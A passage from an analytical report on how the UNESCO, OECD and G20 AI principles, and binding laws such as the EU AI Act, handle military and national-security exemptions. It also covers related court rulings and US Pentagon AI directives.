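Delegates may have raised military use without the final report recording it. The informal consultations handled more than 300 amendments, but the report describes perhaps thirty proposals. Many delegates withdrew amendments that found no support, so a withdrawn proposal on weapons might not appear in the report. The report also relies on a separate preliminary report for most of the April session, when delegates dealt with the paragraphs on scope and aims. *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence*, by Natorski (2024), describes "intense negotiations of every detail", which is hard to reconcile with the report's short list of disagreements.

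UNESCO's rapporteur seems to have named countries largely according to whether they asked her to note their positions. She does not mention the dispute over data sovereignty, which divided at least five governments on a question closely tied to state power. She also credits no changes to Bulgaria, although Mariana Todorova, one of the drafters, told the Bulgarian news agency BTA that the final draft contained six Bulgarian edits (*UNESCO Draft Recommendations on AI Ethics Include Six Bulgarian Redactions*).

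China's absence from the report therefore means very little. China may have stayed quiet, got what it wanted through the written comments, or spoken without asking for its remarks to be recorded. It did raise amendments in November, but the Japanese ministry describes them only as technical. The available evidence doesn't show whether China opposed the sentence on mass surveillance or accepted it willingly.

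Other documents could help identify who proposed these changes. On 31 May 2021 UNESCO circulated a version of the draft with the proposed amendments to the preamble and paragraphs 26 to 141. If it lists their sponsors, it is the first place to check for who proposed the sentence on mass surveillance. The word "weaponization" was removed too early for that version to show the change, so whoever proposed removing it is more likely to be named in the 48 sets of written comments or the record of the April session.

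## What was bargained over at the OECD and the G20

UNESCO's rapporteur named some of the countries that objected to particular words, but no comparable account is public for the OECD or the G20. The available sources are a chronology, some remarks by OECD officials, and successive versions of the texts. Neither text contains a security exemption, but it is much harder to tell whether governments left one out on purpose.

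### How the OECD text was made

The OECD began working on AI in 2016. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy, made up of digital officials from member governments, agreed to form an expert group to work out what a set of principles should cover. The group included more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities, civil society and the technical community. According to the OECD, it met four times, in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February 2019.

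The committee turned the experts' final paper into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted it on 22 May, eight months after the experts first met. Forty-two countries signed up that day. They were the 36 OECD members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019).

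If governments argued about scope, they probably did so in the committee, the least documented stage. The OECD published the list of experts, but there is no public record of the amendments governments proposed in committee or of who opposed them. A delegation may have raised defence and dropped it, or the subject may never have come up. The OECD's list of the experts' sectors doesn't mention armed forces or intelligence services, though "government" could include either.

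### Why the United States joined

The first Trump administration supported the OECD's AI principles in 2019 even as it was pulling away from several other international agreements. An unnamed OECD official told the National Observer that the Americans wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology. They also worried that Europeans were becoming the world's rule-setters after the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy division, said the United States had been "making compromises" throughout the negotiation, but the newspaper did not report what they were.

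OECD officials also said that the United States was among the governments keen to reinforce democratic values centred on human rights. Alexander, writing for the Commerce Department, similarly called the OECD unique because its members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation, and described it as a place where the United States could keep promoting "a pro-innovation agenda".

Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, called the agreement "a historic step" and urged more nations to join, according to The Hill's *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*. At the New Delhi summit in 2026, he said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions are easier to reconcile if Washington's aim in 2019 was partly to head off stricter European rules with a mild text it had helped write.

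None of these reasons concerns defence. A government that expected the principles to constrain its armed forces would have had a strong reason to seek an exemption, and the final text contains none. American officials most likely assumed that the principles didn't apply to the Pentagon, which adopted its own set nine months later. But they may have asked for an exemption and given it up as one of Carblanc's compromises.

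### What silence means at an economic organisation

Neither the 2019 Recommendation nor the current version contains the words "defence", "military" or "national security". "Security" appears several times, mostly in reference to protecting systems and data. No paragraph exempts a ministry, a sector or a type of user. The closest thing to a limit is a repeated qualifier that what AI actors should do depends on their roles and the context.

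The OECD's introduction to the Recommendation gives slight support to a broad reading, because its list of sectors that already use AI includes "healthcare and security". But the introduction is background material, which the OECD warns may not reflect its members' official views, and "security" there could easily mean cybersecurity or guarding buildings.

A defence ministry can point to the OECD's remit. The OECD describes itself as a forum for the "economic, social and environmental challenges of globalisation". AI principles from such a forum that don't mention military use probably weren't written with it in mind, even if military systems meet their definition of an AI system.

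OECD drafters do write security exemptions, which weakens that argument. The OECD's Privacy Guidelines of 1980, which the 2019 preamble cites, are also voluntary. They allow exceptions for national sovereignty and national security, which governments should keep as few as possible and make known to the public. The committee therefore had a model to copy. Perhaps it left the exception out because it wanted the AI principles to apply to everyone, or because it thought them too general to need one.

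Security agencies may find it more convenient if the AI principles don't mention national security than if they include an exemption with conditions. A government is supposed to say so publicly when it relies on the exception in the Privacy Guidelines, but it has no exception to announce if it assumes the AI principles don't apply to its intelligence service.

### When the OECD did address security agencies

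The OECD's *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities* (2022) also complicates the remit argument. Ministers and representatives of all 38 OECD members and the EU adopted it on 14 December that year at a meeting in Gran Canaria. It contains seven principles for how police and national security authorities obtain personal data from companies and other private bodies.

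The subject came from the same digital policy committee. Its review of the Privacy Guidelines had found that no international text set out the safeguards governments apply when they obtain such data for security purposes. Work started in February 2021, and experts from 33 members and the EU met 18 times over two years. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, said in *Global business welcomes adoption of OECD Principles on Government Access* (2022) that the discussions brought privacy, national security and law enforcement officials together in the committee for the first time. If so, the committee had written its AI principles three years earlier without that mix of officials, which supports the view that the drafters were not thinking about intelligence agencies.

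Governments took on the subject for largely commercial reasons. In July 2020 the EU's highest court had struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, chiefly because of American surveillance law. The declaration doesn't mention the case, but its stated aim is to promote trust in data flows between countries. The signatories also agreed that, where their laws require safeguards for data sent abroad, they would count a destination country's effective use of the principles in its favour. This gave governments an incentive, absent from the AI Recommendation, to show that their intelligence agencies follow rules.

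The seven principles are more concrete than anything in the AI text about government power:

| Principle | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Binding law sets the purposes, conditions and limits of access |
| Legitimate aims | Access is not excessive, and governments do not use it to suppress dissent or to disadvantage people solely because of traits such as ethnicity or religion |
| Approvals | More serious intrusions need stricter approval, which may come from a judge |
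| Data handling | Only authorised staff handle the data, and they keep it only as long as the law allows |
| Transparency | The legal framework is public, and companies may publish total numbers of requests |
| Oversight | Impartial bodies can obtain information, investigate and deal with breaches |
| Redress | People have remedies for violations, though governments may withhold whether their data was accessed |

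The principles do not mention AI, but they cover the "processing" of data as well as access to it. If the police ordered a phone company to hand over location records and then ran a model on them to pick out suspects, the rules on approval, handling and oversight would apply to both steps. The principles would not clearly apply if the police bought the same records from a data broker. The signatories only noted calls for more work on purchased data, publicly available data and data that companies hand over voluntarily. *OECD Countries Adopt Agreement on Government Access to Personal Data* (2022), by the American privacy group EPIC, highlights the same passage.

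These gaps matter for AI because photographs scraped from public websites and location data bought from brokers are obvious inputs for surveillance systems. The principles also leave out data that the state collects itself, such as footage from police street cameras used for face recognition, because it is not obtained from a private body. The declaration does not cover weapons or military operations either.

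The declaration is also fairly undemanding in what it does cover. Ministers wrote that the principles reflect their countries' "existing laws and practices", and phrased them as descriptions of what governments do rather than what they should do. Each country interprets them subject to its own legal framework. The declaration is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, since it calls for little that members did not already say they were doing. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, points out that it is also not legally binding.

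Even so, the declaration disproves the strongest version of the remit argument, because it shows that the OECD can address intelligence services and police by name when its members want it to. It did so with security officials present, among governments that regarded each other as like-minded, and for an economic purpose. Armed forces are a harder case, because nothing in the declaration suggests that members would let an economic organisation write rules for their militaries.

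A defender of the narrow reading can instead argue that members needed two years of separate talks to say anything about security agencies, so they presumably didn't believe that a general text already covered them. This inference is reasonable for privacy, where the existing guidelines contained an explicit exception, but weaker for AI, where there was no such exception.

### What the revisions added and left alone

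The committee, by then called the Digital Policy Committee, reopened the AI text in 2023. It began with the definition of an AI system, which the Council changed on 8 November. The new definition replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives" and recognises that some systems keep adapting after deployment. Both changes matter for safety, because a model can learn aims from its training that nobody wrote down, and may later behave differently from the version its developers tested.

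In December 2023 officials answered a questionnaire that covered the risks of advanced AI, among other topics. The committee's report to ministers, OECD (2024), found the principles fit for purpose overall but proposed updates, mainly because of generative AI. The Council adopted the revised text on 3 May 2024.

The new text covers misuse as well as the mechanisms for overriding, repairing and decommissioning dangerous systems. Safeguards such as human oversight should now address risks from "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse". Developers of a general-purpose model might read this as a reason to plan for a customer who turns an office assistant into a tool for tracking dissidents. AI systems should avoid unreasonable security risks as well as safety risks, and the description of a system's life cycle now includes its retirement.

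The 2024 revision also made the text less strict in at least one place. Under the 2019 version, people harmed by an AI decision were supposed to be able to challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The revision kept the chance to challenge the output but called for explanations of data and logic only "where feasible and useful". The OECD described the change as clarifying what information AI actors should provide.

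Governments again left out any scope clause on security. This omission is more significant than the one in 2019 because the same committee had finished its principles for police and intelligence access to data seventeen months earlier, and negotiators in Brussels and Strasbourg had been arguing over security exclusions in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. The OECD noted in its report that both texts had adopted its updated definition of an AI system. Both also needed separate clauses to exclude defence and national security, which suggests that the definition alone does not exclude them.

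Someone at the OECD very likely thought about security in 2024. Members may have decided that a debate over scope would delay an otherwise easy revision, or they may have liked the ambiguity. The public documents don't show which delegations proposed the changes or whether any suggested an exemption.

### What survived the move to the G20

Japan, which held the G20 presidency in 2019, took the OECD text to a joint meeting of trade and digital ministers in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June. Every G20 member attended. In its newsletter, MIC Communication News, the host ministry described the outcome as the group's first agreement on AI principles. G20 leaders met in Osaka on 28 and 29 June and welcomed the principles in their declaration (G20, 2019).

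The G20's five principles are the OECD's word for word, apart from American spelling, although China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia had no seat at the OECD. The changes are in the surrounding text.

| Subject | OECD, May 2019 | G20, June 2019 | OECD since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights and democratic values | AI actors should respect them | Same words | Kept, with "human-centred values" added |
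| Human control | "Capacity for human determination" | Same words | "Human agency and oversight", including against misuse |
| Ability to override or shut down systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included, "as appropriate" |
| Definition of AI actors | Includes those who "deploy or operate AI" | None | Same as 2019 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Cited in the preamble | Not cited | Cited in the preamble |
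| What governments do with the principles | "Promote and implement" them | "Support" them | "Promote and implement" them |
| Follow-up | Committee reports to the Council | None | Committee reports to the Council |
| Defence or national security | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The most surprising sentence the G20 kept from the OECD's principles asks AI actors to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Among the G20's members, Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, and China was by then using AI for mass surveillance in Xinjiang. According to the OECD, its secretary-general, Angel Gurría, told the leaders in Osaka that they were affirming AI that "respects ethical and democratic values". Governments could accept this wording more easily because the G20 never defined democratic values or set up any way to monitor them. China's ruling party also lists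 democracy among its official "core socialist values", so China could sign without admitting any inconsistency.

Some governments in Osaka refused proposals that they thought would disadvantage them. In *AI and the G20*, Stal describes the controversy over the Osaka Track, a parallel effort to develop international rules on data. India and South Africa stayed out, largely because they wanted to keep control of their own data policy. No member is known to have refused the AI principles, presumably because members expected them to have less effect.

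The G20 annex uses the term "AI actors" without defining it, which weakens the case that the G20 principles cover security agencies. A government could claim that the term means companies and not an air force or a police department. The part addressed to governments doesn't strengthen that case, because it is about investment, skills and regulation, and the G20 ministers offered it only as "guidance for consideration by policy makers". A critic can still reply that the annex acknowledges the OECD text as its source, and that nobody proposed another meaning of "AI actors".

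The cuts may have been made for space, since an annex to a communiqué has little room for preambles and definitions. The working drafts from Tsukuba are not public, so it is unclear whether China, Russia or anyone else asked for the cuts, or whether the Japanese hosts made them in advance to avoid a dispute.

### From Osaka to Chapel Hill

Later G20 presidencies kept the principles on the agenda mostly by mentioning them. After the Saudi presidency of 2020, leaders returned to them in New Delhi in 2023 and Rio de Janeiro in 2024. In Rio they favoured rules that encourage innovation while upholding human rights, transparency, safety and privacy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration* (2024). They also paid more attention to development and work than leaders had in Osaka. Two months earlier in Maceió, digital ministers had discussed AI under the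 heading of sustainable development and reducing inequality, according to their declaration (G20, 2024).

In November 2025 the leaders meeting in Johannesburg reaffirmed the principles and recalled the two earlier declarations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025). The United States boycotted the summit and did not sign, for reasons that had little to do with AI. AP's *Takeaways from the first G20 summit in Africa* cites Washington's opposition to South Africa's agenda, especially on climate change, and the Council on Foreign Relations also cites President Trump's dislike of multilateral institutions.

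South Africa's task force on AI came closest to raising the question of scope. Its 2025 meeting welcomed UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 and acknowledged UNESCO's Recommendation and the G20's own principles, according to the G20 statement. The UN resolution applies only to non-military AI, but welcoming it doesn't limit the G20 principles in the same way, and the G20 did not claim in its statement that it did.

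The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025. The US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) lists prosperity through "limiting regulatory burdens" as the first priority. The United States had refused to sign the last reaffirmation of the AI principles, but it did not drop them altogether. G20 ministers "acknowledge" the group's previous work on AI, "including the G20 AI Principles", in the statement they issued at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026. Their separate document on AI skills, G20 (2026), contains a similar line.

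"Acknowledge" is a weaker verb than "reaffirm" or "support", and the surrounding language has changed too. The ministers promised respect for "fundamental freedoms" without mentioning human rights or democratic values. They also called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while leaving room for international talks. The same sentence appears in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which they adopted alongside the statement.

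A government could quote that sentence to defend a security exemption, but the same argument would support exempting any other use of AI, because the sentence doesn't distinguish security from anything else. It protects a country's freedom to regulate hospital software as much as its freedom to regulate drones. It also addresses who makes the rules for AI without specifying what those rules should require.

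Defenders of exemptions may find more support in the G20 ministers' call for governments to apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate, and to write new ones only for problems that existing law can't adequately address. Applied to defence, this would leave military AI to military law and doctrine, as the division-of-labour view recommends. The ministers didn't draw that conclusion. Their examples of public services that could use AI include health care, education, transport and emergency management, but not the police or the armed forces.

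The G20 ministers' statement was milder than news reports suggested. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) reported that ministers had called on countries to refrain from rules that hinder innovation. The statement warns only that "outdated or inflexible" regulation can restrict innovation, and it accepts risk-based approaches, so other members evidently did some bargaining too.

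China accepted the sovereignty language but kept asking for more international rules. Its vice minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told the meeting that Beijing wanted a global governance system with broad consensus and supported the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Both governments could accept a sentence that left each country in control of its domestic policy and allowed international talks to continue.

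IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reported a consensus among the Group of 20 nations, but the ministers more carefully described themselves as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill". South Africa's attendance was in doubt because Trump had said in late 2025 that he would not invite it to the 2026 summit. Leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the South Asian Herald, and could still strengthen or drop the reference to the AI principles. The drafts of the September statement, like those from Tsukuba, are not public, so it is not known who wanted "fundamental freedoms" in place of "human rights", or who insisted on keeping the 2019 principles in the text.

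## Whether a security exemption can be kept narrow

Governments that rely on an unwritten exemption from the OECD or G20 principles never have to explain how far it goes. Legislators who write binding AI laws have had to put the exemption into words, and lawyers can test that wording against difficult cases. Binding law is therefore the best available evidence on the critics' charge that governments can widen their exemptions at will.

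### Three written exemptions

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed clause. Article 2(3) of the final text, published by the Council of the European Union, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as companies or agencies market or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Council of Europe (2024) wrote two exemptions into Article 3 of its Framework Convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Matters of national defence fall outside the treaty, and a state need not apply it to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI developed and used only for defence or national security if a presidential decree specifies it.

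| | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test looks at | The purpose of each sale or use | The activity, and its link to defence or national security | The system's purpose, in development and in use |
| How close the link must be | Exclusive | "Related to" is enough | Exclusive |
| Who decides first | The supplier or agency | Each state, for itself | The government, by decree |
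| What happens when the use changes | The Act covers the new use, even a temporary one | The convention applies once the link to security ends | On a literal reading, the system loses its exemption |

The word "exclusively" does the most to keep the EU exemption narrow. A company that sells one system to both an intelligence agency and a police force has to make it comply with the Act, because policing is not an exempt purpose. Few general-purpose models would meet this condition. The words "in so far" limit the exemption to the intelligence agency's use of the system, so the Act still applies when the police use it. Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs printed before the articles, confirms both results. It also states that the Act does not apply when an agency buys an ordinary commercial product and uses it for national security.

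The exemption depends on a system's purpose, whoever uses it. A private contractor that analyses intercepts for a spy agency is exempt, but an army that uses image recognition to find flood survivors is not, because the recital treats humanitarian work as a separate purpose. This is sensible, because if everything an army did were exempt, a government could escape the Act by giving the army civilian jobs. The drawback is that outsiders can see who is using a system much more easily than they can see why. The Act also doesn't define national security, defence or military purposes, although Article 3 defines 68 other terms.

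The recital justifies each half of the exemption separately. The reason given for defence is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework", which is the division-of-labour argument. The reasons given for national security are that the EU treaties leave it to member states and that "specific national rules" apply to it. But the exemption applies whether or not a country has any such rules for AI.

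The Council of Europe's convention exempts activities "related to" national security, a much looser test than "exclusively". For example, a border agency might screen every traveller, mostly to find people who have overstayed a visa and very occasionally to find a spy. This screening arguably relates to national security, but that is clearly not its exclusive purpose. The convention pairs this broader exemption with an "understanding" that exempt activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

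Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". The phrase fits the defence clause better, since that clause has no conditions. The Council of Europe (2024) states in its explanatory report that the convention is not meant to create new human rights or human rights obligations. An agency exempt under the security clause therefore escapes the convention's requirements on oversight, transparency and accountability, but remains bound by the human rights treaties its government has joined.

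Korean legislators chose the strictest wording. Read literally, their exemption doesn't cover a commercial product the army buys off the shelf, because it wasn't developed only for defence. The EU exempts that use. But much depends on the decree, which the Korean government can amend without a vote in the National Assembly.

### A face recognition system lent to police

Suppose a country's military intelligence service buys a system to identify people in video from a foreign war. Two years later it lends the system to the police, who connect it to cameras in a railway station to look for an armed robber.

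The original purchase is exempt under the EU AI Act and the convention, and in Korea if the decree covers it. A supplier that made the system only for the intelligence service is also exempt, and may never have written the technical documentation that the Act requires for high-risk civilian systems.

Under recital 24 of the EU's AI Act, the Act applies as soon as someone uses a military system for law enforcement, "temporarily or permanently", so even a weekend loan to the police is enough. The police, as the new user, must then make sure the system complies. This may be hard, because the information they need would have to come from a supplier that never had to produce it.

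Live face recognition in a public place is among the uses that the Act prohibits, with exceptions for police. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Armed robbery is on the list. Before switching on the cameras, the police would need:

- a national law that allows the practice;
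- an assessment of its impact on fundamental rights;
- an entry for the system in an EU database;
- authorisation from a judge or an independent authority.

In an emergency, police can start using the system before they have authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. The Act imposed none of these constraints on military intelligence.

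The constraints are weaker if the police run the system on last week's recordings. The Act classes this use as high-risk rather than prohibited, and most of its requirements for such use have yet to take effect. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. Data protection law applies in the meantime. The Omnibus also amended other parts of Article 2 but left the security exemption unchanged.

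A second gap concerns how the system's face database was built. The Act prohibits AI systems that "create or expand" face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. Military intelligence is exempt, so it could have built its database this way. The police could then argue that they are only searching an existing database, not creating or expanding one. A court might reject that argument, but the Act's wording leaves room for it.

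The police might also avoid using the system themselves by sending a photograph to military intelligence, which runs the search and returns a name. This shouldn't get around the Act, because the Act defines law enforcement to include activities carried out on behalf of the police.

The Act's boundary is least clear if the man in the station is a suspected terrorist. The Act lists preventing a terrorist attack as a police purpose, but doing so is also a standard example of protecting national security. Military intelligence could run the search for its own reasons and later pass the result to the police. Neither Article 2(3) nor the recital settles when that becomes law enforcement.

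Under the Council of Europe's convention, the hunt for the robber is ordinary policing, so the treaty covers it, though the obligations are general. A state could probably invoke the security clause when hunting the terrorist. In Korea, lending out the army's system would move it from an exempt category to a closely regulated one, because the Act classes biometric analysis for criminal investigations as "high-impact" AI. But the duties for high-impact AI fall mainly on businesses that supply it, and an army that lends out a system is not clearly such a business.

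All this depends on somebody outside the two agencies learning about the loan. Article 2(3) contains no duty to report a change of use. The police are supposed to register the system, but a force that wanted to hide the loan could leave it unregistered.

### Whether outsiders can review the claim

The EU's Court of Justice gave its main answer on 6 October 2020, in two judgments on communications data. The first, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, concerned a British law that had allowed ministers to order telecoms companies to hand over data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. The second, La Quadrature du Net, named after a French digital rights group, concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to retain data on nearly everyone's communications. Several governments argued that EU privacy law didn't apply, because the EU treaties leave national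 security to member states.

The Court disagreed, because EU law regulated how telecoms companies handled their customers' data. A national law that compelled those companies to store or transmit data therefore came under EU law, whatever its purpose. This reasoning does not apply where a state intercepts communications itself and imposes no duties on companies. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) summarises the result as an exception for "purely governmental practices".

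The judges also defined national security, which the AI Act's drafters later declined to do. Under their definition, it includes preventing activities "capable of seriously destabilising" a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism, but not the general risk of crime, even serious crime. An armed robber in a railway station would therefore not be a national security matter. When a serious threat to national security is genuine and either present or foreseeable, a government may order companies to retain everyone's data for a limited period, but a court or independent body must be able to review the order and make a binding decision.

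The Court's reasoning may not carry over to the AI Act. The Act's exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private company's involvement no longer brings an activity within the law. According to Vogiatzoglou, member states responded to the 2020 ruling by proposing similar wording for a new privacy regulation in 2021, and later got it into the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou argues that the clause conflicts with the case law, which ranks above the Act. That is debatable, since the Court was interpreting the scope of existing privacy law and legislators can generally give a new law a narrower scope. It is clearer that data protection law still applies where an agency's AI system uses personal data that companies or police originally collected, and for many surveillance systems it may be a more important limit than the AI Act.

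Another weakness of review is that it can improve a scheme's procedure without ending the scheme, as happened in France. In April 2021 the country's highest administrative court accepted that the threat to national security was serious enough to justify general data retention, provided that the government reassessed the threat regularly. The government has since renewed the order every year. Belgium's Constitutional Court, applying the same European judgment, annulled the Belgian law a day after the French decision.

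A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel considered a more permissive clause in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting the transit of Ukrainian goods through Russia to Central Asia. Russia relied on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Russia argued that only it could judge whether the clause applied, and that the panel could not review its use of the clause. The United States, though not a party to the dispute, took much the same view.

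The panel in Russia – Traffic in Transit split the clause into parts. A panel can decide for itself whether there is a war or an emergency, since that is a question of fact. A state may largely define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show they are genuine. It also judges what is necessary, as long as the measure is not too remote from the emergency to plausibly protect those interests. Russia passed this test and won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency.

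So even the phrase "it considers" did not make the exemption fully self-judging. But the test is lenient, and it worked because Article XXI lists circumstances that a panel can check. The Council of Europe's security clause has no such list. Rulings are also hard to enforce. In December 2022, panels found that American steel and aluminium tariffs did not qualify as security measures, and the United States rejected the rulings and appealed to a WTO body that had no members left to hear the case.

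No court enforces voluntary texts, but governments could still use the WTO panel's questions in diplomacy. They could ask a state that claims an exemption which interest it is protecting and how the exemption plausibly helps. The state could refuse to answer, but governments could learn something from the refusal.

### Vague terms

Civil society groups objected to the AI Act's exemption while the Act was still a draft. The European Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only systems for military purposes. Later that year Slovenia, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, added national security. In *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, which seven other groups endorsed, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law pointed out that the EU treaties never define "military purposes". It asked whether a force that scanned people's faces on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission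 would be exempt, and whether the answer would change if a civilian unit on the same mission did the scanning.

The group argued more broadly that nobody can reliably label a technology as being for national security in advance. A developer won't build one version of an investigative tool for drug gang cases and another for bomb threats. The group's main example was Pegasus, the phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus was nominally for national security, but agencies reportedly also used it for law enforcement and abused it on a massive scale. The group feared that governments would similarly revive prohibited AI systems by relabelling them as national security tools.

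The final wording answers some of the group's questions. It extends the exemption to private companies, which is the outcome the group least wanted. The recital separates humanitarian uses from military ones but leaves the position of peacekeepers unclear. Legislators did not adopt the group's proposed safeguard, which would have prevented a security exemption from displacing EU law for any activity otherwise subject to it.

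The complaint about vagueness is well founded, as the example of the terrorist in the railway station shows. The prediction that governments will exploit that vagueness is harder to assess. The exemption grew during drafting, but it has applied only since February 2025, which leaves little time for abuse or litigation. Commercial incentives might limit such exploitation. Vogiatzoglou doubts that building separate systems purely for national security will be profitable, and expects suppliers who serve both markets to need one version that complies with the Act and another that doesn't. But a supplier could sell the compliant version to everyone, since the Act doesn't stop security agencies from using it. A second version makes sense mainly for the agencies campaigners worry about, those that want something the Act forbids.

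### Civil rules that affect defence anyway

Some people in defence have the opposite complaint. In *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, Cheverton (2025) warns armed forces and intelligence agencies that their exemptions are "porous" because so much AI is dual use. Cheverton, who spent fifteen years in Britain's defence ministry, wrote the paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence and intelligence customers, sponsored it.

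She describes three ways in which civil rules could affect exempt agencies. First, the rules could change what is on the market. If a law restricts police use of covert surveillance tools, suppliers have fewer customers, and the tools may become more expensive for intelligence agencies or never appear. Second, courts could interpret civil law in ways that limit what agencies do at home, especially in counter-terrorism, or that make agencies liable for harm outside military operations. Third, compliance could add hidden costs and risks. A public register might list the commercial model underlying a secret military tool, which would help an enemy look for weaknesses.

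These are mostly forecasts, and some are less worrying than they sound. The AI Act already puts police systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Higher prices also differ from a legal restriction, since a defence ministry can pay a company to build what the civilian market no longer supplies. Still, the basic mechanism is plausible, because armed forces buy a growing share of their software from companies that design it for civilian customers, and an exemption cannot make those companies offer a product they have stopped making.

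Cheverton wants defence officials to take part in debates on civil regulation and to adopt civilian technical standards and risk-assessment tools wherever they can, mainly to save money and make systems work together. She doesn't conclude that the exemptions should be wider. Her advice would also reduce the problem with the borrowed face recognition system, because if military intelligence had bought one built to civilian standards, the police would have received test results and documentation with it.

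## What national defence doctrines put in place of the principles

Legislators who leave defence out of a civil AI law usually assume that other rules take over. The EU's AI Act states this assumption in recital 24, and defenders of exemptions from the voluntary principles rely on it too. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and India are a fair test of it, since all five endorsed the G20's principles in 2019 and have armed forces that want AI. The United States and Britain also adhere to the OECD's principles, and all five except the United States adopted UNESCO's Recommendation.

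The assumption that national defence doctrines replace the voluntary principles holds best in Britain. The United States published more detailed rules than Britain's in 2024 but withdrew them in June 2026. India has announced a framework for evaluating military AI, and Russia has described a concept to other governments. China's public papers on military AI mostly offer advice to all countries.

### The Pentagon's five principles

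The exemption in Executive Order 13960, which governs AI in civilian agencies, depends on the term "national security system". Federal law applies the term to computer systems used for intelligence, for code-making and code-breaking related to national security, for commanding military forces, or as part of a weapon. It also covers other systems critical to a military or intelligence mission, but not payroll software, even at an intelligence agency.

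When President Trump signed the order, the security agencies already had two main sets of principles to follow instead. The Pentagon had adopted its principles in February 2020, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, had published an ethics framework that summer.

Under the Pentagon's principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that people use appropriate judgment and care and remain answerable for what a system does. "Equitable" means that they take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. A system is traceable if staff understand how it works and can audit its data sources and design. It is reliable if it has a defined use and engineers test it for that use throughout its life. "Governable" covers switching a system off. The list is close to the OECD's, but it omits openness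 to anyone outside the department.

The principles are a short list of adjectives, too general to guide a programme manager's daily work. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how officials tried to turn them into procedure. The Biden administration's deputy defence secretary reaffirmed the principles in May 2021 and set six priorities for applying them. A 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, divided these priorities into 64 tasks and assigned them to offices across the department. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, while the armed services and defence agencies carry it out and have to find the staff themselves.

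### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

Pentagon officials first signed Directive 3000.09, the department's rule on autonomous weapons, on 21 November 2012, under President Obama. The first Trump administration left it in force. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group.

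The Biden administration revised the directive in January 2023. According to the Department of Defense's summary, designers must allow the people in charge of a weapon to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Each weapon must perform properly under realistic conditions, and those who use it must follow the law of war. Developers must also ensure that weapons containing AI are consistent with the 2020 principles.

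Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. Some types are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

These requirements are less restrictive than many people assume. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The word "appropriate" also has no fixed meaning. For a ship's missile defences, officials may decide that a sailor who watches a screen and almost never intervenes provides an appropriate level of judgment.

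The US defence directive easily meets the OECD and G20 principles, which call only for human control suited to the context. UNESCO's Recommendation, which the United States never endorsed, is stricter than the directive.

### The October 2024 framework

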